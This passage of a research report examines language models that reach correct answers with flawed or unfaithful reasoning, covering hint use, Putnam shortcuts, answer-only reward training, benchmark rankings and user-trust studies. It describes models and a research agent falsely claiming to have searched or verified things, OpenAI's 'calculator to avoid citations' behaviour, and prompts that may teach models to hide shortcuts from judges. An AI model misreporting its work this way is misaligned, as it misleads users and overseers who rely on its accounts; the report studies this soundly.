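The answers in Young's study were all wrong, because the hints were misleading. Measuring the problem among correct answers would require hints that point to the right option. A model could then copy the option from the hint and write a valid derivation for it. The answer and the derivation would both be correct, but the implied account of how the model reached the answer would be false.

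Models may also mention a hint that had no effect. In tests of GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI found reasoning traces that referred to a hint and seemed to use it, although the final answer showed no sign of its influence. OpenAI thinks grading errors probably explain this, but it could not rule out that the model had overstated its use of the hint. Counting how often models mention hints would miss such overstatement.

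### Illogical steps to correct answers

Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for what they call unfaithful shortcuts in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a very difficult mathematics competition for university students. An unfaithful shortcut is a clearly illogical step that helps the model reach its answer but is never identified as illogical in its output. The shortcut rates cover only correct answers, unlike the rates from reversed questions and hints.

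In one solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed the sum 2 + 4 + 8 + …, which grows without limit. It applied the formula for sums that have a finite value, got −2, and then reached the correct final answer, 17/21.

The team selected 215 problems with answers that are hard to guess. A judge model answered eight questions about each step of the correct solutions, and the researchers reviewed every flagged solution by hand. The last column of the table shows the share flagged by a newer judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, apparently without that review.

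| Model | Correct answers | Confirmed shortcuts | Rate | Newer judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 13 | 18.8% | 34.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 114 | 5 | 4.4% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81 | 3 | 3.7% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 172 | 2 | 1.2% | 9.9% |
| Qwen 72B | 41 | 10 | 24.4% | 43.1% |
| QwQ 32B | 115 | 1 | 0.9% | 16.5% |

The rates for the last two models differ from those in the paper, which gives 8.7% for Qwen 72B and 2.4% for QwQ. Those figures equal 10 out of 115 and 1 out of 41, so the paper seems to have swapped the two models' totals. Elsewhere the paper gives a total of 51 for Qwen 72B, which would make that model's rate 19.6%.

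The confirmed rates are probably too low, because nobody reviewed the solutions that the judge passed. The newer judge's rates may be too high. The original judge even marked 73 of 2,817 steps as shortcuts in genuine solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems, perhaps because those solutions are terse.

The evidence that these steps are wrong is much stronger than the evidence that they are unfaithful. Claude may have actually used the −2 to reach 17/21, in which case the solution accurately records bad reasoning. The main evidence against this is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it graded its own work in a separate chat, found a clearly illogical step in all 13 solutions with confirmed shortcuts. Arcuschin and colleagues take this as a sign that the model could tell the reasoning was bad. But it also found such a step in 40 of its other 56 correct solutions, so this is weak evidence.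 They accept that they have not ruled out honest mistakes.

They found a clearer sign of unfaithfulness in solutions where an error disappears without comment. In a word problem about bananas, GPT-4o wrote the equation y = 2 × y, which is true only if y is zero. A later step gave y as 140 without mentioning the change. If the written steps had produced the answer, the incorrect equation should have made it wrong. A judge model found such cases in at most 2.1% of correct answers for any of five models on three sets of school and university questions. The team suspects the models had memorized many of those answers from their training data.

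### Reports of work done

Some of the Putnam solutions also describe work they don't contain. One problem is to find the whole numbers n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for any n from 2 upwards. The conclusion is correct, but the solution contains no such examination. Qwen 72B similarly wrote that it had reached its correct answer to another problem "after testing and verifying", but its working contains no test.

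A false report of work is both unfaithful and confabulated, and it can be hard to detect. A reader can see that a short solution lacks a proof, but can tell whether an agent visited a web page only by reading its log.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, describe a case of this kind. (None of the other Wang studies above is by this group.) The task was to find the title of an essay by a history PhD candidate who later gave seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019. The main agent passed the search to a second agent, which reported that it had searched comprehensively and that the historian Alexis Peri matched the seven talks. The log contains no searches by the second agent, and several of the talks that agent listed were not clearly about the siege.

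The main agent accepted the report and added that it had confirmed Peri's education, the essay and its acknowledgements. Its final response gave the correct title, *Heroes, Cowards, & Traitors*, and repeated that it had independently verified every condition. Many of the judge models that later examined the log found nothing wrong, probably because the answer was right.

A log can be incomplete, so this case doesn't prove the searches never happened. The same uncertainty applies to the cosine Claude claimed to have calculated.

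Wang and colleagues collected 2,790 logs from agents running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Starting from errors proposed by language models, experts found at least one harmful error in 36.9% of the logs that ended in a correct answer. That is about 500 of roughly 1,370 logs, judging from the paper's other percentages. This counts any mistaken or unsupported judgment that affected the path to the answer, such as a miscalculation or a misread condition. The figure is therefore close to the share of correct answers with flawed support, although the logs include working that the user may never see. The share with false reports of work is smaller, but the paper doesn't give it separately.

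An agent can search competently and still overstate what it has established. Only 2.9% of the search stages in the logs contained one of these errors, compared with 60.5% of the stages where an agent chose between candidates and 51.8% of those where it wrote its final answer.

OpenAI tracks a related deceptive behaviour called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which its researchers first reported in GPT-5.1 Thinking. Judging by the name, the model runs a calculator where the user would expect it to find and cite a source. To test GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI had it rewrite the last response in a sample of past ChatGPT conversations and labelled the results automatically. The company concluded that a very large increase in misaligned behaviour was unlikely. The test covered responses of all kinds, so it doesn't measure how often the behaviour accompanies a correct answer.

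### Sound explanations written afterwards

A valid argument justifies an answer even if the model reached the answer first. Mathematicians often guess a result before proving it, and the proof is still valid. The schoolbook method that Claude gave for 36 + 59 also justifies the answer, although Claude hadn't used it. The citation for Berlin is just as useful for checking the fact if the model had already reached the answer without it.

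Researchers disagree about whether to call an explanation unfaithful if the model had settled on its answer first. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) counts reasoning as unfaithful if the model constructs it to rationalize an answer it has already settled on. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) warns that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still be faithful, and that reasoning written before then may not be. To test when the model settled on its answer, the paper cuts off the reasoning after each sentence and asks for an answer. If further steps no longer change the answer, the model had probably settled on it already.

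Unfaithful support can therefore be entirely true, so adding these rates to the rates of false support could count some answers twice. Suppose 10 of 100 correct answers cite a source that doesn't support them, and 14 have citations that played no part in the answer. Between 14 and 24 answers would have at least one of these problems, but someone checking the sources would object to only 10. In a system that adds all its sources afterwards, every citation could be accurate but unfaithful. Support can also be faithful but false, as in the invoice example if the model really did add up its two wrong products.

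The Putnam shortcuts are an exception. Their steps are invalid, so they count as flawed support even if they faithfully report how the model found the answer.

But the defence of later explanations doesn't cover reports of work done. A good argument for the essay's title would not make it true that the agent had checked the historian's talks. The defence also fails when someone uses an explanation to predict what the model will do next. A reader who trusted the hemisphere argument would expect Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer yes when the question was reversed, and would usually be wrong.

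Readers have to check the explanation even for an ordinary factual question. Gemini argued fluently for "no" whether or not "no" was correct, so its argument was not evidence that its answer was right. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is more useful for rejecting an answer, when a reader finds a flaw in the reasoning, than for confirming that the answer is correct.

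## Why rewarding correct answers leaves their support unchecked

Developers often train reasoning models with much the same rule that benchmarks use for scoring. In this method, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem several times, a program compares each final answer with a reference answer, and training makes the matching attempts more likely. Because the program compares only final answers, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a full derivation.

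Guesses usually fail, though, so they earn the reward less often. Rewarding correct answers seems to improve mathematical reasoning overall, but in one large experiment, about 30% of the correct answers to a typical training question still had flawed reasoning. In small vision models, it made the reasoning less consistent with the answers.

### A simple model of guessing

The following model is an illustration and isn't fitted to any data. Suppose a system derives the answer soundly with probability d and otherwise guesses, and each guess is right with probability g. It answers correctly with probability d + (1 − d)g, and the guessed part of that is (1 − d)g, so:

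flawed-support rate = (1 − d)g / (d + (1 − d)g)

The table uses g = 0.2, the chance of guessing right among five options.

| Probability of a sound derivation (d) | Answer accuracy | Flawed-support rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 92% | 2.2% |
| 0.6 | 68% | 11.8% |
| 0.3 | 44% | 31.8% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 64.3% |

Guesses are equally likely to be correct in every row. The rate rises because harder questions produce more guesses and fewer sound derivations. This matches the rise with difficulty that experts and judge models have both measured. The model also predicts that the rate will fall as systems improve on a fixed test, if g stays the same.

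But g probably rises too, since stronger models' shortcuts succeeded more often in Ren and colleagues' study. If d rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and g from 0.2 to 0.45, accuracy rises from 44% to 72.5%, but the flawed-support rate only falls from 31.8% to 31.0%.

The model leaves out a lot, including good derivations that contain a harmless slip, which account for most of the errors in the physics study. It also treats all questions as equally hard and does not distinguish a system that admits to guessing from one that invents an argument.

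Grading only the answer gives a system a reason to guess. At d = 0.3, a system that said "I don't know" instead of guessing would have a flawed-support rate of zero, but its accuracy would drop from 44% to 30%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, that abstaining never has the highest expected score under right-or-wrong grading. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including Humanity's Last Exam, nine give no credit for abstaining.

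"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, with one point for a correct answer, zero for abstaining, and a deduction of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, so a guess with a 20% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and abstaining is better. (At t = 0.75 the penalty should be 3 points, not 2 as the paper has it.) This would discourage blind guesses, but it wouldn't check the model's reasoning. A model that is 95% sure it remembers the answer should still give it at either threshold, whether or not it can derive it.

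### Outcome-based and process-based feedback

In 2022, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind published an early study of answer-only training, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They compared two ways to train a 70-billion-parameter model on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. For outcome-based feedback, which depends only on the final answer, the model wrote many solutions and then trained on those that reached the correct answer. For process-based feedback, which also covers the steps, the model learned to imitate complete solutions written by people.

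For each test problem, the model wrote 96 solutions. The researchers picked one either by majority vote on the answer or with a reward model, which scores solutions. People then looked for major mistakes in 200 solutions with correct answers from each version.

| Training | How the solution was picked | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
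| Process-based | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome-based | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Process-based | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

The two kinds of training gave similar accuracy, but outcome-based training left many more reasoning errors. The error rates are rough, however. The outcome-based model's 19.8% is an average across raters. It would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough. The process-based model's range, 4.8% to 18.0%, overlaps with the outcome-based model's range.

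A model trained only on whether its final answers were correct had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two, and correctly answered 12. Nothing in the training discouraged that sentence, because the answer was right.

The reward model in the table had also learned only from final answers, yet its scores for individual steps matched human labels 85% of the time and the answer-based labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. When Uesato and colleagues trained the outcome-based model against a reward model of this kind, instead of directly against the answers, the error rate fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They suspect that recognizing a good step is easier than working out the final answer. They also warn that the result may be limited to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right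 answer. Even in mathematics, it may not hold for harder problems whose answers can be guessed.

### Remembered answers

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. Four annotators then sorted the flaws in the solutions that reached the right answer into six types.

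| Type of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Testing three cases and declaring a rule | 21 |
| Miracle step | The right expression appears with no valid derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, when the largest one happens to be | 18 |
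| Irrelevant error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

The first, third and fifth types are mostly inadequate support, and they make up 73 of the 131 cases. In one illustration of a miracle step, a wrong equation gives x = −827, but the next line has the correct value, x = 73.

To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and listed its 64 most probable answers. The list contained the correct one for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. They take this as a sign that the model had memorized some answers, though they accept that the evidence is only correlational. The sample is also small, probably about 20 miracle steps. For one problem whose answer is 809, the list also included 807, 808 and 810, which seems as consistent with the model estimating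 the answer well as with remembering it.

The researchers then rewarded the model for its reasoning instead of its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each training problem, and a small reward model used it to score each solution from 0 to 10. On the test problems, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113, but irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118.

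One problem shows how that can happen. Each move reflects a point in the x-axis, shifts it up by 2, and reflects it in the y-axis. After six moves the point is at (−7, −1), and the question is where it started. The answer-trained model mistook each of the three steps in a move for a whole move, so it undid two moves instead of six. Its argument was invalid, but its answer, (−7, −1), was still right because every two moves return the point to where it was. The rubric-trained model reached the same answer with a valid argument, proving that two moves cancel out. It then made an error in an optional check, writing (7, 1) instead of (7, 3).

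The overall share of correct answers with flaws fell much less than miracle steps did. The annotators found flaws in 152 of 403 correct answers from the answer-trained model (37.7%) and in 153 of 457 from the rubric-trained one (33.5%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The counts by type also leave out every solution that Gemini gave full marks under the rubric, so they miss the flaws that the rubric couldn't detect. Still, the rubric-trained model produced 304 sound solutions, compared with 251 from the answer-trained model, mostly because it got more answers right.

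### The argument that answer rewards favour sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that rewarding correct answers improves reasoning even though nobody checks the reasoning. Their proof mainly assumes that sound reasoning has a higher probability of reaching the right answer (α) than unsound reasoning does (β). In the guessing model, α is 1 and β is g.

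The training method they study compares each attempt with the average reward for the same question. Attempts that beat the average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. If p is the share of attempts with sound reasoning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the expected push is:

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

unsound reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

With d = 0.3 and g = 0.2, the average reward is 0.44. Ignoring σ, a sound solution and a lucky guess each get 1 − 0.44 = +0.56. But four guesses in five fail and get −0.44, so guesses average −0.24. Training therefore favours derivation over guessing on average, even though it rewards a correct answer equally whether it was derived or guessed.

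The push disappears once every attempt at a question is right, because no attempt then scores above or below the average, so any remaining flaws stay. The proof also treats unsound reasoning as a single category. Suppose 30% of attempts derive the answer and always succeed, 30% recall it and succeed nine times in ten, and 40% guess blindly and succeed one time in ten. The average reward is 0.61, so recall, which averages 0.9, gets a positive push too. Unsound reasoning as a whole still becomes less common, as the proof requires, but recall and its miracle steps become more common. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce bad reasoning when their assumption fails, but this example shows that it can also happen when the assumption holds.

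#### CoT-Pass@K

Lucky guesses inflate Pass@K (the same metric as pass@N), so the researchers needed a different measure to test the argument. They used CoT-Pass@K (chain-of-thought Pass@K), which credits a model only if at least one of its K attempts has both a right answer and reasoning that a judge model approves.

One study compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after training with answer rewards. With enough attempts, the untrained model caught up with the trained one on Pass@K, and some researchers have taken such results to mean that training only makes a model's existing abilities more reliable. But on CoT-Pass@K, which also requires correct reasoning, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests at every K up to 1,024. In one rejected solution, the untrained model assumed that a rhombus was a square and still got the correct answer, 480. The trained model's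 advantage was less clear on two easier problem sets, and it had no advantage on a set that included many physics problems.

The soundness of the model's reasoning also improved during training, but slowly. After 400 steps, the model got nearly every attempt right on most of its training questions, yet for the median question, the judge approved the reasoning in only about 70% of the correct answers. The proof would predict this result if the training pressure toward sound reasoning ran out while some flaws remained.

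All of this depends on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model. The team asked it for three verdicts on each solution and checked some cases by hand. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested the judge on 720 correct solutions by newer Qwen models. It approved 90% of them as written and 92% after the researchers had changed one number in the middle. Two larger judges were no better at noticing the change. Passing these solutions is partly defensible, because a single altered number in a long solution may look like a typing error, especially if later steps use the right value. But cutting the last quarter of the reasoning hardly affected the approval rates either.

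The judge must detect some flaws, or the untrained model's scores would not have dropped so much. But it probably misses many, so the true share of sound reasoning could be well below 70%. The 70% figure could also be too low, since the judge rejected 10% of the unaltered solutions.

Wen and colleagues also tested the reasoning without the judge's verdicts, by training fresh copies of the original model on solutions from different stages of training. Copies trained on later solutions were more accurate, and those trained on the last solutions nearly matched the trained model's accuracy. The later reasoning was evidently more useful to learn from, although this test again measures usefulness by correct answers.

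### Vision models

Results for models that answer questions about images are less encouraging. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026; not the Zhao of the citation audit) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on counting and spatial questions, rewarding correct answers. As training went on, accuracy rose, but the reasoning agreed with the model's answer less often. They call this agreement "faithfulness", though it does not mean that the reasoning produced the answer.

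*Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) reports figures for the same starting model trained on different questions. In the paper's example of an inconsistent response, the reasoning reaches −11, but the final answer is 10, which is correct. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Reward | Answer accuracy | Correct and consistent | Inconsistent share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
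| None (starting model) | 49.0% | 47.3% | 3.5% |
| Answer only | 53.6% | 47.4% | 11.6% |
| Answer, plus a score for each step | 49.1% | 46.8% | 4.7% |
| Answer, plus a judge's score | 53.8% | 52.3% | 2.8% |
| Answer, plus a judge's ranking of the correct solutions | 55.9% | 54.7% | 2.1% |

Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 4.6 points but raised the share of responses that were both correct and consistent by only 0.1 points. Ranking the correct solutions against one another improved both measures, so improving consistency didn't require giving up accuracy.

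These percentages understate how often correct answers have flawed support, because reasoning can agree with the answer and still be false. *ContextRL* (2026) describes a model that chose the right option on a question about magnets after misreading two facing south poles as attracting each other. A check that compares only the reasoning and the answer would miss this error because it doesn't compare either with the picture.

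Zhao and colleagues found that rewarding consistency kept a model's reasoning and answers aligned but could also backfire. When some training questions included helpful or misleading hints, the model learned to follow the helpful hints instead of judging which ones to trust. Results varied a lot between training runs. Leading commercial models, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were much more consistent than the small open ones, so the drift between reasoning and answers may not be typical of the best systems.

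### Which predictions hold

The vision results seem to contradict Wen and colleagues' proof, perhaps because the proof's assumption barely applies to them. Zhao and colleagues used a prompt to suppress reasoning in five vision models that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning. Across 25 comparisons, accuracy never fell by more than 2.3 points, and the two largest changes were gains of more than 5 points. If a model does about as well without reasoning, then α and β are nearly equal and the reward has almost no effect on the quality of the reasoning.

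*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) supports this explanation. On tasks where reasoning had little influence on the answer by the end of training, models trained without any reasoning improved about as much as models trained with it. Training first on a small set of good worked solutions increased the reasoning's influence on the answer. A theoretical paper, *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), concludes that rewarding correct answers teaches correct steps only for some problems and starting models.

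The evidence supports the guessing model's prediction about difficulty well, but support for its prediction that rates fall as models improve is mixed. Taşaltı and colleagues found that the average gap between Pass@K and CoT-Pass@K shrank from 19.7 points for older models to 4.1 for newer ones. Better reasoning could explain that, but so could a judge that approves nearly any response with a correct answer. Ren and colleagues found that newer versions of GPT and Claude did not have clearly lower rates among correct answers, which is what one would expect if guesses were improving along with derivations.

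Rewarded mistakes don't always multiply during training, even though a model could learn to exploit them. In programming, the reward usually comes from passing a set of tests, and one audit found that the tests for 25% to 28.5% of tasks accepted at least one wrong program. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that when a model trained on such faulty tests, the amount of reward going to wrong programs stayed flat throughout, and the model still improved.

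## What answer-only scores can and cannot show

Flawed support affects some uses of benchmark scores more than others. Scores that count only answers separate strong models from weak ones fairly well, and they predict how often a model will answer similar questions correctly. They are less reliable for choosing between close competitors. They are also a poor guide to whether a model's explanations are sound, though people use them to decide whether to rely on those explanations.

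### Ranking models

In Ren and colleagues' study of solution hacks, removing the correct answers that the judges flagged changed the order of the top five models.

| Model | Answer accuracy | Rank | Support-adjusted accuracy | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 1 | 38.0% | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 2 | 41.7% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 3 | 34.8% | 5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 4 | 37.5% | 4 |
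| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 5 | 40.4% | 2 |

The other six models kept their places, and the rank correlation between the two scores across all eleven is 0.92. Two models change order only if they differ more in flawed support than in accuracy. Kimi K3 was almost as accurate as GPT-5.5 and had fewer flagged answers, so it moved ahead. GPT-5.2, with an accuracy of 19.6%, would overtake GPT-5.5 only if about two-thirds of GPT-5.5's correct answers had flawed support.

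The new order at the top is also uncertain. With about 320 questions per model, a score near 40% has a margin of error of about five points, and the top three scores are within four points of each other. Gemini had an advantage because it was one of the judges and the panel could flag its solutions only by a unanimous vote.

Kimi K3 also failed to respond to 7.2% of the questions. If the published scores leave those questions out, counting them as failures would lower its support-adjusted accuracy to about 38.7%, behind Gemini and roughly level with GPT-5.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score would fall much further, since it failed to respond to 22.7%. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the top rankings are unsettled than that Kimi K3 ranks first.

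The two kinds of score disagree much more when answers are easy to guess and hard to derive. On IneqMath, a benchmark of inequality problems, Grok 4 had the highest answer accuracy on the leaderboard but gave far fewer sound solutions than GPT-5, so answer accuracy would have misled someone choosing a model for proofs. The B-Clean filter, which removes questions that models can answer without the image, also changed the ranking of models on two of three benchmarks.

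### Predicting success on new questions

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and 16 of those answers rest on flawed support. The best forecast for another 100 questions of the same kind is still 80 correct answers, not 64, because the model's guesses should succeed about as often on the second set as on the first.

The forecast fails when the new questions block the shortcuts that worked on the old ones. For example, a multiple-choice question might become open-ended, or the user might need a proof. In two experiments, researchers deliberately blocked shortcuts to test the effect.

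#### Forbidding shortcuts

Ren and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a set of hard questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, for 1,008 solutions per prompt. They compared a standard prompt with four that discouraged shortcuts:

- The ban-list prompt named the forbidden shortcuts.
- The necessity prompt required the model to show that its answer was the only possible one.
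- The guardrail prompt explained the grading rule and allowed a search through candidates where that was a proper method.
- The pre-commit prompt had the model plan its derivation first and mark each key step as derived or guessed.

All four let the model abstain by stating that it could not solve the problem rigorously.

| Prompt | Answer accuracy | Correct and not flagged | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
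| Standard | 41.5% | 34.7% | 0.0% |
| Ban-list | 38.3% | 34.8% | 13.2% |
| Necessity | 37.6% | 34.1% | 16.5% |
| Guardrail | 39.8% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Pre-commit | 33.3% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

Ren and colleagues argue that if the models could have derived the answers they reached by shortcuts, forbidding the shortcuts should have increased the share of sound answers. Instead, that share barely changed under three of the prompts and fell under the strictest. They conclude that much of the score the models lost had never reflected an ability to derive the answers.

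That is a reasonable reading of the first three prompts, but the pre-commit prompt also removed sound answers. It lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, and 3.4 of those points were answers that the judges would have passed. Most of that loss came from Claude Opus 4.7, whose share of sound answers fell from 41.2% to 33.0%. Gemini's share fell only from 43.2% to 42.6%.

In physics, the models had rarely reached correct answers through shortcuts, so the pre-commit prompt had little score inflation to remove. It still cut the share of sound answers from 26.7% to 20.9%, because the models declined problems they could have solved.

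The models were not very good at choosing when to abstain. Under the pre-commit prompt, they were right on 43.0% of the questions they still answered, compared with 41.5% of all questions under the standard prompt. Their accuracy on answered questions was somewhat higher under the guardrail prompt, at 45.8%.

On the easier competition problems, forbidding shortcuts sometimes raised the share of sound answers. The necessity prompt raised it from 51.9% to 56.2% in mathematics, and the guardrail prompt raised it from 52.4% to 64.3% in chemistry, although the chemistry figures cover only 42 solutions. The models had apparently been taking shortcuts on some problems they could solve properly. A flawed solution is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot produce a sound one, at least on easier problems.

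The prompts may also have taught the models to hide their shortcuts. The team wrote them using the same expert labels it had used to refine the judges, so the prompts described much of what the judges looked for. The judges had missed 39% of hacks in solutions written without such instructions. If they missed more in this experiment, the number of sound answers under the stricter prompts is too high.

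#### "None of the other answers"

*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) replaces the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers". For example, if a question asks for the largest planet and offers Jupiter, Mars, Venus and Earth, the new option replaces Jupiter and becomes the correct answer. A model that has learned that Jupiter is the largest planet can still get the question right, but merely associating "Jupiter" with "largest planet" no longer leads to the correct option.

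The study used 13,346 questions from MMLU, a public benchmark covering 57 subjects, and 950 from a private set of Spanish university entrance questions. Models lost between 10% and 93% of their original accuracy, depending on the model, the question set and the language. The table gives some of the results for the English version of MMLU.

| Model | Original questions | Modified questions | Accuracy lost |
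|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 86% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 29% | 28% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14 points higher than DeepSeek-R1-70B on the original questions but 20 points lower on the modified ones, so a forecast based on the ordinary score would have picked the wrong model.

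The paper emphasizes that o3-mini, the most accurate model on the original questions, was not the most robust, because another model lost a smaller share of its accuracy on the modified ones. But o3-mini was still the most accurate on the modified questions, so its original score was a good reason to choose it. The relative loss is also misleading for weak models. Llama-2-7B lost about the same share as o3-mini, mainly because its original accuracy was not far above the 25% expected from guessing and had little room to fall.

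GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9% is far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must have avoided the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that the models learned from their training data that "none of the others" is usually wrong. Some of the lost accuracy therefore reflects a bias against that phrase, which a model could have even if it understood the question.

The average loss was 57% on MMLU and 50% on the private questions. The team takes the larger loss on MMLU as a sign that the models had memorized some of it, though the two sets also differ in subject and difficulty. The evidence from translation is less clear. The 2025 paper also treats larger losses in a question's original language as a sign of memorization, but the team's summary of its later article, *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes the differences between English and Spanish as minimal.

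All of these models are old, and the ones trained for reasoning generally lost the least. Current models would probably lose less, but these results can't show how much less.

### Relying on an explanation

Answer accuracy is a poor guide to whether an explanation is sound. The five models in the first table had accuracies within about four points of one another, but the judges flagged between 8.2% and 23.9% of their correct answers. The IneqMath models compared earlier had accuracies between 66% and 76%, but their flawed-support rates ranged from 29% to 92%.

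This would matter less if users noticed bad explanations themselves. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Critical or Compliant?*, a study of 800 people. Each participant read one AI judgment, and its explanation, about whether the behaviour in a pictured situation was morally acceptable. Some explanations were sound. In others, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail. Participants reported whether they saw an error and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

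| Verdict | Explanation | Reported an error | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Sound | 4% | 4.45 |
| Correct | Missing step | 31% | 3.72 |
| Correct | Contradiction | 55% | 3.10 |
| Correct | Invented detail | 51% | 3.02 |
| Wrong | Sound | 27% | 1.97 |
| Wrong | Invented detail | 78% | 1.43 |

About half of the participants missed an invented detail when the verdict was correct, compared with 22% when it was wrong. But they were not necessarily worse at telling good explanations from bad ones. With a correct verdict, an invented detail raised the share reporting an error by 47 points, from 4% to 51%. With a wrong verdict, it raised the share by 51 points. People seem to have been more willing to report an error of any kind when they disagreed with the verdict, and judge models behave similarly when an answer looks wrong.

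Participants trusted a correct verdict with an invented detail more than a wrong verdict with a sound explanation, but much less than a correct verdict with a sound explanation, so those who noticed the problem took it into account. Confident wording made errors harder to spot. Across all explanations, 40.5% of people reported an error when the tone was confident and 50.4% when it was hedged.

These were moral questions, and a verdict counted as "correct" if it matched the label in an existing data set. Reasonable people could disagree with some of those labels. Participants were also asked directly whether the reasoning contained an error, which may have made them more alert than ordinary users.

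#### What people learn from a wrong explanation

In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) studied how correct advice with a wrong explanation affects the people who receive it. They asked 160 people to identify the architectural styles of buildings, first alone, then with one of four kinds of support, then alone again. Participants then described how to tell the styles apart. ChatGPT scored these descriptions, and its scores agreed well with those of two human coders.

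| Support received | Accuracy with support | Accuracy afterwards | Score for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Correct advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Correct advice, correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Correct advice, wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

A wrong explanation was worse for people than a correct one while they had the AI's help. It also left them understanding the styles less well than people who received the same advice with no explanation. This is the clearest evidence that flawed support can do harm even when the answer is right.

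The paper also states that wrong explanations damaged people's ability to do the task alone, but its tests don't support that. People who had seen wrong explanations were not significantly less accurate afterwards than any other group, and they improved by 11 points from their first unaided attempt. They could have learned the styles from the correct labels while ignoring some of the explanations.

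In a smaller experiment, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (*Explanations considered harmful*, 2024) gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles with answers from a simulated ChatGPT. When the AI's answer was correct, students did significantly worse if its explanation was misleading, but their confidence did not change significantly. One puzzle asked which word didn't belong. The AI correctly chose "flowers", but said the other words were colours, when they were names of flowers. The puzzles with misleading explanations were different from those with good ones, so they may simply have been harder.

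Studies differ on whether flawed explanations raise or lower trust. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites some studies in which explanations raised trust even when they were incorrect, and others in which nonsensical explanations lowered it. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) found that people rate explanations as better and more helpful when they support a correct answer. If so, user ratings can't replace checking the support, because a correct answer makes bad support look better.

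### The case for scoring only answers

A person who can check an answer independently doesn't need the explanation. Multiplying six primes shows whether they produce the required 32-digit number, however the model found them. In the earlier invoice example, a bookkeeper who confirms the $588 total with a calculator can pay the invoice, as long as nobody copies the two false products into the accounts.

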